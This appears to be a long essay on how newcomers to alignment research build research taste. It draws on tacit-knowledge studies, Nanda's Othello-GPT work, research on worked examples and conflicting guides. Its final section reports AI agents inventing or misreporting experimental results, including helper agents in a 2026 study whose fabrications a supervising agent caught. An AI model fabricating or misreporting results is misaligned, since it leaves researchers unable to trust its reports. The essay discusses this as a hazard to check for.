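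Some of the researchers Olah quotes reject the first exercise. Christian Szegedy says that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Sergey Gorbunov tells students not to listen to established researchers, and admits that this advice can be used against itself. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns about survivorship bias, and suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

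### Can experts tell which idea will work?

A mentor's ratings are only useful if the mentor can judge ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a narrow version of this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, most of whom had published on the topic they were assigned. For each of 45 pairs of ideas from published papers, five researchers read summaries and predicted which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair.

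The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what coin tosses would achieve. Using the best performer on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised accuracy to only 60%. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared sense of quality, because five people guessing at random would do so about 69% of the time.

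With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. The task was also harder than everyday judgment in one respect, because both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper, whereas a mentor rating a beginner's list can help just by spotting ideas that couldn't succeed or that somebody has already tried. Predicting which method wins a benchmark is also a different skill from knowing which question matters.

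Still, the result is a reason to treat a mentor's score as a weak signal and to pay more attention to the mentor's reasons, which the beginner can check. Learning from outcomes may work better here than learning from opinions. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers, and it got 64% of the same questions right.

### Lasers and sapphire

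The sociologist Harry Collins studied skills that are easier to check. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he spoke to had managed it using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one failed. One visit often wasn't enough, and people had to go back or call again.

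Part of the reason was that nobody had thought to write down what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

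Written instructions could also lead readers to take too much care. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found electrodes that precise impossible to make and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

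*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes the skill of measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. Physicists express this as a number called Q, and they wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but nobody in the West had got above about 50 million. A Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Moscow scientist for a week, without success. They tried 20 arrangements on their own over three weeks and reached only 20 million. After another week together in June 1999, they measured over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated this at Stanford with no Russians present.

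The Glasgow physicists learned many small things from their visitor, such as how to save time pumping air out of the chamber and how much grease to put on the silk thread that held the crystal. He sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. But they said they learned patience most of all. When several runs in a morning gave the same value, they had been tempted to accept it, while their visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result. His patience is very close to research taste, because he was judging whether a disappointing number came from the crystal or from his own technique.

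Collins calls the laser scientists untypical and probably unusually well suited to his argument, since the field was new and the work involved physical apparatus. Some of them also withheld information from competitors, which isn't evidence that the information couldn't be written down. In the sapphire case, an Australian group briefly mentioned repeating the result independently, so a visit wasn't strictly necessary.

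### How much of this carries over to code?

Alignment researchers who run experiments on language models mostly work in code, which records many details that a circuit diagram leaves out. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat 22 highly cited AI studies from 2012 to 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each and not contacting the original authors. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 studies with shared code and data, and 5 of the 15 with only shared data. Badly documented or incomplete code hardly seemed to matter, but poor descriptions of the data did. The sample is small, and authors who share their code may also do more careful work.

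Attempts to reproduce papers without their code seem to fit Collins's account better. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), he reproduced 85% of the results when the authors helped him and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably exaggerates how much contact helps. Large replication projects in other sciences found no similar benefit from involving the original authors.

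Software can now recover some of the missing details. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes code to reproduce a paper, guided by Collins's later classification of tacit knowledge. It adapts code from the papers that the target paper cites, runs and corrects the result, and learns conventions from groups of similar papers. On 40 recent papers, its results differed from those of the official code by about 10% on average.

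However, all these studies are about copying. Researchers building the laser could see whether it fired, and the system that Li and colleagues built can compare its results with the numbers in the paper. A researcher choosing what to do next has no known result to check against. A code repository usually leaves out the experiments that researchers dropped and their reasons for dropping them, so shared code helps a reader carry out an experiment much more than choose one.

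### What a text can do

In the sapphire study, Collins lists several kinds of knowledge that people pass on in person, which help to explain why writing can convey some parts of taste and not others. Sometimes an author leaves out a detail for lack of space or to protect a trick. Sometimes the author doesn't realise that the reader needs it, as with the capacitor. Authors could fix both by writing more. Some knowledge, like the right amount of grease, is hard to understand without seeing or feeling it. Authors also do some things without knowing that they matter.

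| What a text can do | Parts of taste | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it on | Names for the different kinds of judgment, lists of explanations to rule out, common mistakes, approaches that have failed | To remember it at the right moment |
| Only point to it | What a clean experiment feels like, how much care to take, which odd results are worth an afternoon | Examples, ideally with someone experienced commenting on them |
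| Recommend practice | Predicting results, choosing projects, knowing when to give up | Many attempts, and a way to find out which were right |

The first row could be longer. Collins suggests that experimenters report how hard a measurement was to get right the first time and how hard it still is. An alignment paper could say, for example, that a probe worked only on the ninth attempt, after five weeks, and now works on about half of new models. A reader whose third attempt had failed would know to keep going. Reporting this would take two sentences, but Collins concedes that it would look like weakness under current conventions.

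Good examples can move some things out of the second row. The researcher who noticed the full stop could publish the ten oddities they found that month, then say which two they pursued, why, and what came of them. Readers could make their own choices before reading on. A polished essay rarely includes the eight they ignored, but a recording or research log might.

For the third row, a text can do little more than describe the exercise, as Nanda and Olah do. Some of Olah's exercises need a willing mentor or other researchers to interview. A reader working alone can still predict the results of experiments and papers, which trains the judgments that get the quickest feedback, but will get much less practice at choosing projects.

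Learning through practice also depends on correct feedback. Collins told Physics Today that in the early 1970s he wanted to compare how the skills for building lasers and detecting gravitational waves spread. He could see who had succeeded in building a laser, but scientists disagreed about whether a good gravitational wave detector should be detecting anything at all, so he couldn't tell who had the skill. They eventually settled the question by argument and broad agreement.

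Conceptual alignment research is in a similar position. Someone who trains on a mentor's ratings will get better at predicting that mentor, and may mistake this for better judgment. Olah's fifth exercise is the only one aimed directly at this problem. A researcher on embedded agency and one on interpretability could also rate each other's lists of ideas. Each would find out how much of their taste comes from the people they work with, though not which ideas are good.

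## What do livestreams and research logs show that essays leave out?

Some alignment researchers have recorded themselves at work, shared their working notes, or described a project in the order it happened. These records show researchers making decisions before they know the outcome, which essays rarely do.

### The recordings and logs

Nanda posted his first recorded session on 1 November 2022, according to the *mechanistic interpretability* index on his website. Transformers normally get a separate signal marking each token's position. To see what would happen without it, Nanda trained a tiny model to repeat the previous token, a task that depends on word order. He found that a two-layer model could still learn the positions.

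Nanda spends 15 minutes of the video trying to find out why the training error kept jumping. A viewer later spotted the probable cause. Nanda had apparently used a maximum where he needed a minimum in the code that set the learning rate, so the rate kept growing when it should have levelled off. By step 1,000 it would have been ten times too high. He would have had no reason to mention this in a paper.

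By 2023 Neel Nanda had put seven hours of research sessions on YouTube and had another 16 hours unreleased, he said in The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He also records himself reading papers aloud and commenting on them, but those videos explain finished work.

Perez keeps a research log, a dated record of experiments, results and next steps. He starts a document when he starts running experiments, and adds plots, statistics and his interpretation as results come in. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* links to one of his old logs as an example. He uses logs to remind himself what he did, to discuss results at weekly meetings and to show other people, and he sometimes tidies one up for readers who know less about the project. An outsider may struggle to follow a log like this, because Perez wrote it for people who already knew what he was trying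 to do.

More recently, Wong (2025) wrote a blog series about repeating earlier experiments on a model that plays the board game Othello. His version plays on a smaller board and predicts legal moves 99.97% of the time. Nanda worked on the original model in 2023, and his account of that project is the most useful for seeing how a hypothesis changes.

### A weekend with Othello

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, turning over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without ever showing it a board (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but only with non-linear probes, which are small neural networks. These were wrong about 1.7% of the time,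 compared with about 20.4% for linear probes.

Nanda thought this was odd. He expected models to store information as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can find. A more powerful probe might itself be computing the board from simpler information. He gave himself a weekend to investigate, spent about 20 hours on it, and reported the result in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The same series of posts ends with an account of how he reached it.

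He knew nothing about Othello, so he first played against a computer for up to an hour. He then loaded 4.5 million games, although he later thought 10,000 would have been more than enough. He also spent about four hours making attractive plots.

He had no clear next step. He could have taken apart the non-linear probes, but that seemed like a lot of trouble, so he measured how much each layer contributed directly to the model's choice of move. He also looked at the attention heads and noticed that some attended only to every other move, which was his first clue, though he didn't recognise it.

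Next he tried activation patching, which needs two inputs that differ in one important way. Changing an early move in a game can make later moves illegal, and he couldn't think of a principled way around this. He settled for changing only the last of 30 moves, which made C0 an illegal move. He then copied activations from the original game into the altered one to see which would make the model treat C0 as legal again. The attention patterns showed alternating bands, but he missed the clue a second time.

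The individual neurons were more helpful. Only about ten seemed to matter for C0. After a detour to look at neurons in general, he found that copying a single one recovered 75% of the difference, and he dropped everything else to study it.

Nanda looked at the boards for the 30 moves, out of 3,000, at which this neuron was most active. In some, D1 was black and E2 was white, and in others the colours were reversed. He then swapped the colours on alternate moves, so that each square showed whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. After this change, the boards shared a pattern, and the neuron responded when D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. If C0 is empty, that is exactly when the player can move there and capture the disc on D1.

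This gave him the idea that linear probes failed because the players take turns. If the model stores +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. These two cases cancel out for a linear probe trained to detect black discs on every move.

Nanda wanted to check more neurons first, but he was late for work, so he trained a linear probe straight away. He trained it on one player's turns at a time and guessed which layer and settings to use. The probe worked. He then reversed the model's value for one square, and the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

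### What the paper reports

The formal paper on this result is *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). It introduces the idea about whose disc is whose as the "key insight" and then gives the evidence.

| | Nanda's account of the process | The paper |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to every other move | A clue he missed twice | Evidence that the model thinks in terms of "mine" and "yours" |
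| Linear probes | One quick attempt with guessed settings | 99.6% accuracy at best, against 75.0% for probes that look for black and white |
| Changing the board inside the model | One square in one game at first | 1,000 test cases, with average errors falling from 2.7 to 0.1 |
| Controls | Skipped to save time | An untrained network and a guess based on the most common colour |

The first row is the most useful for a beginner. By the time the paper presents the alternating heads as a supporting fact, their meaning is obvious. Nanda's account shows that an experienced researcher could look at them and learn nothing, because he didn't yet have an idea that would make them interesting.

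The result wasn't obvious beforehand either. Nanda later heard that Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was working from a simpler linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had thought the model's representation really was non-linear.

But the paper has much better evidence that Nanda was right than his account does. His early tests of changing the board were a few case studies, which he called the weakest part of the investigation, and the paper's tests were larger. Someone who copied his weekend of work and skipped the later work could easily publish a fluke.

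The account also has gaps. He calls it somewhat stylised, and he can't remember exactly how he thought of reversing the colours, the moment a learner would most like to see. A recording might have captured it if he had been thinking aloud. Writing up the project took him much longer than the 20 hours of research, which helps explain why researchers don't write such accounts more often.

### Three modes of work

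In an interview with The Inside View, Nanda describes three modes of research, which cut across his four stages of a project. The Othello work includes an example of each mode.

When he is confused, he tries to gain "surface area", meaning things he understands well enough to investigate further. He makes plots and follows his curiosity. Playing Othello, measuring the layers and studying one neuron were ways of doing this. He says this way of working has been his most productive and has led to his biggest insights.

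He tries to confirm a hypothesis by working out what else should be true if it is right, then checking. He tested two predictions that follow if the model keeps track of whose disc is whose. A linear probe trained on one player's turns should work, and changing the value for a square should change which moves the model predicts are legal.

When the results look too good, he worries about wishful thinking and tries to break the hypothesis, which he calls red-teaming. The paper includes such a test. If the model uses the board to choose its moves, it should work out the board first. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that got all 64 squares right with the first layer that got all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes found the moves first, and this became more common towards the end.

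They suggested that simpler rules might be enough once most of the board is full. They then changed the board in 1,000 late positions, and the model's moves still changed to match, averaging only 0.11 errors. So their original claim held only in part, because the model was still using the board late in the game but the board didn't explain everything it did.

Researchers can easily get stuck in one mode, such as exploring without a hypothesis. A viewer of the first recording realised that they had been multiplying matrices and plotting the results without any theory of what the network was doing, so they didn't know what to do with an interesting picture. Nanda replied that it helps to make and test hypotheses, but that exploring without one is also valid, though harder. In the interview he says that somebody with no idea what is going on will find it hard to notice anything surprising, which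 describes well what happened to him with the attention heads.

### What worked examples do for beginners

Education researchers have studied a similar question for decades by comparing students who study worked examples (problems with their full solutions written out) with students who solve the problems themselves.

Sweller and Cooper ran five experiments on algebra students for *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). Some students studied worked examples, while others solved the equations themselves. According to Matuschak's online notes on the paper, both groups studied for the same amount of time, but the students with worked examples then took about half as long on similar problems and made a fifth as many errors. They did no better than the other group when the problems changed even modestly.

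Manson and Ayres explain the benefit by saying that a beginner who has to search for a solution has little working memory left for learning why it works. They also note that Sweller and Cooper had students alternate between studying a solution and solving a similar problem, partly to keep them motivated.

The students who solved problems might have done worse only because nobody helped them. *The worked-example effect* tested this in two experiments by adding worked examples to tutoring software that already helped students with each problem. Students with worked examples took less time in both experiments. They learned about as much as the other students in the first and understood the ideas more deeply in the second. So worked examples can help even when the other students have good support.

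The advantage also depends on how much the student already knows. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe the expertise-reversal effect, in which experienced students learn more by solving problems than by studying solutions. Someone who already knows the steps gains little from reading them again. In *Effects of worked examples and algebra problem-solving skill on error*, Loring compared worked examples with large numbers of practice problems for 63 college students of low, moderate and high skill. The examples reduced errors and mental effort during practice for students of moderate skill. But each combination of homework type and skill level had only about ten students, so this is weak evidence about which skill levels benefit.

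The benefit of watching a demonstration may also be short-lived. Lewis and Barron found that people who watched animated demonstrations completed a task faster than people who learned by trying things out, but the groups did equally well a week later.

### Is research like algebra?

Some parts of research are routine, much like school algebra. Activation patching has a standard procedure, and a learning rate that keeps growing causes the same trouble in any project. A beginner who has watched Nanda handle both can probably do so sooner and with fewer mistakes.

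The important decisions in research are less like algebra problems. Nobody will face exactly the choice Nanda faced when one neuron recovered 75% of the difference, and in Sweller and Cooper's 1985 experiments, worked examples helped students only on problems with the same structure as the examples. The researchers concluded that people may need a lot of practice and a wider range of examples before they can learn a general rule. Some later studies found that worked examples helped with new kinds of problems, and others looked at less well-defined tasks, such as recognising a designer's style. But even those tasks usually have an answer that the teacher knows. At most, this suggests that a beginner should study several different projects, because studying only one could teach them to look for a single important neuron in every problem.

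LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* describes software that first shows students full solutions, then leaves out some of the steps, and finally gives them whole problems. A beginner could use process accounts in a similar way, reading one all the way through, then stopping before each decision in the next to write down what they would do. Five people who watched Nanda's first recording together did something like this, pausing the video to predict what came next.

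After that, the beginner could take the starting question of a third project and work on it for a day before looking at the rest. Repeating a project whose answer is already known, as Wong did, is also good practice at running experiments, but gives less practice at choosing which ones to run.

### Where recordings fall short

Researchers probably work differently when people are watching. Nanda calls it a "great productivity hack" to announce that he will do research on a video call and let people join. Viewers therefore see him when he is unusually focused, and are less likely to see him lose interest in a project or spend a morning answering messages.

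Recordings also leave some things unexplained. One viewer of the first session complained that when a coding assistant filled in details, Nanda didn't say what it had done or why he wanted that. Viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask, whereas Collins's laser builders could telephone the people who had a working laser.

The sessions aren't a random sample either. Nanda chose the question about word order because it would make a good recording, and said he wouldn't have published the video if it had been too messy. He also thinks he was pretty lucky with Othello. He warns that it's easier to work fast with enough experience to know which checks to skip, so a beginner shouldn't conclude that most projects work out in a weekend. A few recordings of failed projects would help correct that impression.

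The recordings also take a long time to watch. The listing for *real-time research walkthrough* includes five of Nanda's research videos, which together last just over nine hours, with nearly five hours on one project. The written account of the Othello weekend takes less than an hour to read, and readers can go straight to the decision that interests them. They miss the pauses and small corrections, but most beginners should probably read an account first and watch a recording only if they want to see how somebody works from minute to minute.

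All this material is about experiments, and conceptual researchers have much less to show on a screen. Christiano's essay on his methodology comes closest to a worked example, because it follows him as he breaks one proposal after another. MIRI's conversations between a transmitter and a receiver would be easy to record, because both people already have to say what they are thinking. A viewer could hear the receiver misunderstand an idea and the transmitter correct them.

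## Why do the guides contradict each other, and how can a reader choose?

Newcomers often read several of these texts at once, as MAIA's fellows do, and the authors disagree on some basic matters. The table lists the main contradictions, along with advice from MIRI and Chan.

| Question | Advice | Contrary advice |
|---|---|---|
| Should I read papers first? | Perez calls reading "generally not very important", and MIRI says not to think of research as "study, then contribute" | Nanda calls it "important to understand how your work fits into the existing literature" |
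| Who decides what matters? | MIRI warns against trying to "figure out top-down what the field as a whole needs" | The summary of Nanda's talk on his team's pivot describes "impact-focused research grounded in empirically testable proxy tasks" |
| Should I publish failures? | Steinhardt is "far less in favor than most people of publishing negative results" | Nanda has had "nothing but positive feedback for publishing negative results" |
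| How hard should I push? | Perez aims to "always have some experiment running" | Nanda tells people to "regularly take time to think and reflect" |
| Where do I start? | Christiano, in *My research methodology*, calls pen and paper "an important first step" | Chan's title is *Touch reality as soon as possible* |

Much of the conflict, though not all of it, arises because the guides were written for different readers. Some of those readers have a mentor, some have experience, and some can run an experiment in five minutes.

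### Reading papers

Perez ranks reading below running experiments, and says talking to colleagues is often a better way than reading to find out what others have tried. He also thinks junior researchers worry too much that somebody has already done their project, because they see other people's work as closer to their own than it is. When he wrote this in early 2024, very few people in alignment were working on the same problems as his team. More people probably are now, which weakens his argument.

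MIRI doesn't object to reading for an overview of the field, but it complains that people who "just read papers" often assume that others know exactly what they need to learn.

Nanda asks beginners to read little more than Perez does, although their advice sounds opposed. For the first project or two, Nanda recommends reading just a few key papers and relying on a mentor, because a literature is easier to learn after some hands-on experience. His trainees and Perez's collaborators may well read about the same amount at first, and both have someone nearby who already knows the field.

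A person without a mentor has to get that knowledge from papers. Two days of searching is a lot compared with an overnight experiment, but not compared with spending three months repeating a published result.

MIRI and Nanda still disagree about whether early reading makes people less original. MIRI wants newcomers to practise independent thought from the start, and worries that a hundred bright people will all ask the same questions. Neither offers evidence beyond their own experience.

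### Choosing a direction

That worry also helps explain why MIRI tells people to follow their own questions. It opens its guide by asking readers what policy would do the most good if everyone in a similar position followed it, and says it wants "a field full of explorers, not exploiters".

Suppose 100 newcomers all work on one popular problem, but any ten of them would be just as likely to solve it, so the other 90 add nothing. If those 90 worked on their own questions instead, and each had a 2% chance of finding something valuable, the field would gain 1.8 discoveries on average, but about 88 of the 90 would find nothing valuable. Spreading out may therefore be good for the field but bad for someone who needs a result by the end of a three-month programme.

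The right advice also depends on the kind of question. Researchers can work backward from safer AI to a proxy task when they have models to test and some agreement about what could go wrong with them. MIRI was writing about problems that nobody could yet state precisely, so there was much less to work backward from. It still wanted people to keep asking what they would need to know to solve the whole problem, which is fairly close to a theory of impact.

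The disagreement about beginners is harder to explain away. Nanda thinks exploration should eventually feel like play, but tells beginners not to worry about this at first because following curiosity requires well-calibrated intuitions. Perez has junior researchers take a general direction from someone senior and look for good methods within it. MIRI wants beginners to choose their own questions from the first afternoon.

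Nobody has compared newcomers trained in these ways. Someone with a mentor doesn't have to choose. They can work on the mentor's project and spend an afternoon a week on a list of their own questions, as Hamming did on Fridays. Someone without a mentor can get most of the same benefit by extending a published paper.

### Publishing failures

Steinhardt doubts that other people can learn much from an unexplained failure, since it rules out only the version of the idea that somebody tried. He makes an exception for failures that offer insight into the cause, and says researchers can already publish those.

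Nanda is more concerned with honesty. He says that admitting a negative result can be emotionally hard, and that researchers are tempted to choose a story that looks good. He sees publishing the failure as part of resisting that temptation.

His team's work on sparse autoencoders meets both standards because the team reported disappointing results together with a likely cause. Steinhardt is right that other people learn very little when a beginner trains one probe with a guessed learning rate and the probe fails.

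They would still disagree about careful failures that nobody can explain. Here Nanda's position seems better, because people who see only the successes will overestimate how often a method works. A short post would be enough if it says exactly which versions the researcher tried. But Nanda credits his good reception to a healthy culture in interpretability, and he is one of the best-known people in that field, so a beginner elsewhere can't count on the same response.

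### Pace

Perez's advice is mainly about keeping the computer busy, and Nanda's is about the researcher's attention. Perez himself says that running experiments constantly doesn't always make sense when they are very quick.

Researchers have time to think during an overnight run. Someone whose experiments take five minutes could run 96 in an eight-hour day without asking whether they were worth running. Nanda's readers need to schedule time for reflection because their experiments are short.

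Mentors matter here too. Perez encourages people to run other experiments while they wait, which uses up the time they could spend thinking. But his collaborators send him daily updates, so he can notice when they are wasting effort. Someone working alone has to check for this themselves, however long their experiments take.

Perez warns that many researchers burn out, and he doesn't tell people to work all the time. He says he built up his own hours over months or years, adding more only when it felt comfortable.

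Perez and Nanda probably do disagree about what produces good results. Perez thinks running many experiments often matters more than being clever or knowledgeable, since the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works. Nanda thinks the choice of what to do next often makes the difference between a failed project and a great one.

### Paper or experiment first

Christiano's method has to be safe whatever neural networks learn, so a test on one of today's models would do little to show that it is safe. Chan is thinking of someone whose plan depends on several published techniques, and thinking alone can't show whether those techniques work together. Both advise starting with whatever gives the quickest relevant feedback.

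Chan also counts a sufficiently precise theory as contact with reality. He quotes the researcher Michael Dennis, who describes this as the point where the theory can correct a researcher.

By that standard, Christiano's failure stories fall somewhere in between. He gives up methods he likes because of them, but he and his colleagues decide which stories are plausible. Chan's standard would leave out a lot of early conceptual work, and Christiano's depends heavily on the judgment of a few people.

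Conceptual questions can also become empirical over time. In a December 2024 review of his own post, Chan says that many conceptual projects from 2022 had since become empirical. So a conceptual researcher should check every so often whether an experiment could now settle part of their question. Chan would also add another reason to start with experiments, which is that most people need concrete results, even small ones, to stay motivated. Conceptual researchers can go months without any.

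### Who needs which advice

Even two people with the same mentor and the same experiments may need opposite advice. Nanda warns that "different people need to hear different advice". Some researchers get stuck in rabbit holes and need to get better at moving on. Others never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist. Telling the first group to persevere would probably make them worse, as would telling the second group to think harder about priorities.

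Chan describes a similar pair of mistakes, planning without testing and trusting results without asking why. He has made both, and says that, stereotypically, people from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum make the first and academic and industry researchers make the second.

In *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, Chan says he wrote much of his advice for his past self and that "the law of equal and opposite advice applies", meaning that for any piece of advice, somebody needs to hear the opposite. He based his post about touching reality on conversations with newcomers in 2022. Two years later the advice was just as true, but fewer readers needed it, partly because newcomers knew that Anthropic wanted junior staff who could produce results quickly.

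### Advice that suits the fault

Readers may also choose the wrong advice to read. In the blog post *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests that people tend to seek out advice that encourages what they already do. His example is Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, which presents selfishness as a virtue. It could help people who always put others first, as it did a friend of his, but he thinks it more often attracts people who are already too selfish.

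Good advice can end up with the wrong readers. Suppose that 70 of 100 newcomers plan too much and 30 run experiments without thinking. An author correctly concludes that most newcomers should run more experiments and writes a guide that says so. This advice sounds unpleasant to the planners, so only a fifth of them read the guide, while three fifths of the experimenters do. The guide then has 14 planners and 18 experimenters as readers, so 56% of them would have been better off with the opposite advice.

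Alexander wonders whether people should automatically reverse any tempting advice, but decides that this wouldn't literally work. Nobody advises people to play more Russian roulette, and the reason is that it would be bad for nearly everyone. He suggests considering the opposite advice only if two things are true:

1. Roughly equal numbers of people plausibly need the advice and its opposite.
2. The reader chose to be in its audience, for instance by being a fan of the blog that published it.

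Advice to use random samples fails the first test, because hardly anybody needs to cherry-pick more, but advice to move faster passes it. A reader who found that advice on a forum where everyone already admires speed should consider slowing down.

Alexander excludes feedback directed at the reader personally. Somebody who has seen the reader's work knows something that the author of a guide can't.

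*The problem with giving advice* mentions that his rule is also advice, so perhaps some people should reverse it. Someone who enjoys being contrary will like it too much. People also sometimes choose the guide they need. Someone who knows that they plan too much may pick up Perez's tips for exactly that reason. One clue that a reader needs the advice is that following it would be uncomfortable. If it would change nothing about their week, they probably didn't need it.

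### Finding out which fault one has

Nanda tells readers that they probably know which way they tend to go wrong. But he also says that researchers who aren't sceptical enough don't notice it, and the same may be true of other faults. A written record is more reliable than a reader's own impression.

A hypothetical newcomer has spent six weeks studying whether a chat model gives riskier medical answers to people who say they are doctors. She has dropped three ideas and has nothing to show. She concludes that she gives up too easily, so advice about perseverance appeals to her. Then she makes a table from her research log.

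| Idea | Days spent | Experiments | Why she dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives doctors riskier answers | 11 | 1 | The difference was small on 20 questions |
| Chat training causes this | 9 | 0 | A paper seemed to cover it |
| The model can tell doctors from people pretending | 10 | 0 | She thought of a reason it might not work |

She has spent ten days on each idea and run one experiment, although each experiment would take about 20 minutes. If she persevered, she would probably just plan more. She has the first of the two faults Chan describes, so she picked the wrong advice.

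The last column shows what she could have done instead. Twenty questions leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so she should have asked 300 before dropping the first idea. For the second, she could have read the paper properly and spent an afternoon checking its result on her own model, as Chan would advise. Steinhardt requires a solid argument that an idea can't work, and her reason for dropping the third fell short of that.

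If her table had instead listed 45 experiments on nine ideas, and she couldn't say why she had dropped any of the ideas, she would need Nanda's weekly review much more than Perez's advice on speed.

It helps to record the reason for each failure when it happens. A commenter on Alexander's post complained that people told him to try again whenever he gave up and called it insanity whenever he tried again, so he was always wrong. The research guides can have the same effect, since some piece of advice will explain any failure afterwards. Another commenter suggested changing the approach if something unforeseen went wrong, trying again if there was too little effort, and, if the task is simply very hard, deciding whether the reward is worth the low odds.

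The newcomer then needs to check her diagnosis. *Advice reversals* (Young, 2016) calls trying advice on oneself the surest way to test it. For two weeks, she could test each idea on the day she has it, and aim to keep or drop at least six because of a result. If she ends up with many results she can't interpret, she has overcorrected.

Young points out that people can test only a little advice this way, and that testing isn't much use when they can't go back and try the other option. Two weeks is long enough to try a different pace or to read less, but far too short to find out whether she should follow her own questions or a theory of impact, because a single project takes months. For that she needs the opinion of someone who knows her work. She could ask almost anyone about the fault in her table, since another beginner would notice the two zeros.

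## How have AI research assistants changed the advice?

Coding agents were still unreliable when Hughes and Perez published their workflow tips in January 2025, but Nanda strongly agreed in a reply that coding with a language model's help was "basically mandatory". In an interview with 80,000 Hours that July, he told newcomers to treat the models like "a bunch of not-very-competent interns". He thought the models were bad at expert work but good at what a junior person does.

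By 2026 the advice was written for AI assistants that could do much more. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* is based on work with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs by itself. When this goes well, the researcher has an idea, describes it to an agent, and does something else while the agent runs the experiment on a rented machine. They then edit the agent's report and think about what to try next, often running several of these loops at once.

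### One experiment, from question to report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat model gives in to a user's false claim more often late in a long conversation. The guides from 2025 and 2026 recommend roughly these steps:

1. **Search the literature.** The researcher describes the plan to a model with web search, and asks for all the relevant papers and for anything the plan overlooks. Nanda thinks people now have much less excuse for repeating old work by accident. For an important paper, he suggests explaining it to the model in one's own words or asking for test questions, because reading a summary doesn't show whether one has understood.
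2. **Give the model context.** Nanda puts key papers and the source code of the relevant library into the prompt. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* recommends keeping all of one's notes in a single channel that the agent can read. People who don't know how to write a prompt can dictate a rambling description of the task, including the mistakes they want to avoid, and have a model turn it into instructions.
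3. **Delegate one experiment.** The agent runs the code from start to finish and writes up a single main result, in enough detail that the researcher can follow it months later.
4. **Check the result.** The researcher reads the report, looks for serious mistakes in the code, and edits the text until it matches what they believe.
5. **Ask for criticism.** They give the report to another model, ideally from a different company, and ask it to find the flaws.

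The third step works better when the code is easy to check. Running the same program twice should give the same output, and a crashed run should resume where it stopped. The researcher should be able to see what is running and what has failed, reuse saved outputs, and trace each saved file back to the program that made it.

Reviewing agents' work takes the most time. Their reports contain a lot of unnecessary detail, so it helps to ask for the result first, then enough about the experiment to understand it, and then the interpretation. For a complicated experiment, the researcher can ask for a single short program that reproduces the main result, read all of it, and run it.

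Suppose that, according to the report, the chat model gives in 12% of the time after two messages and 31% after forty. The short program shows that some of the long conversations are too long for the model to read, so its replies come back empty, and the grading code counts these as giving in. Without those replies, the rate after forty messages is 13%.

*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* advises against checking everything this carefully, because most experiments are exploratory and the researcher can verify a result once other work depends on it. That is sensible for promising results. But if a bug hides a real effect, the researcher will drop the idea, and no later work will prompt a check. It is therefore also worth asking for the short program before giving up on an idea one cares about.

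Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for tasks that run for days without supervision, but only for well-defined jobs with clear success criteria, such as translating old scientific software into a modern language. It advises people to spend most of their time writing the instructions. The agent keeps a progress file and needs a test oracle (something reliable to compare its output with, such as the old software's results), which researchers usually lack for open questions.

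### Invented results, easy wins and flattery

Language models sometimes make things up. When Nanda is worried about this, he asks the model to support its answer with quotations, and checks that they exist. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, has often caught errors by comparing answers from different models, which tend not to invent the same details.

This works for facts that several models could have learned, but not for the outcome of an experiment that only one agent ran. Somebody has to recompute those numbers from the saved outputs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents several days to write a research paper and then studied the logs. They found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers, and it caught all five.

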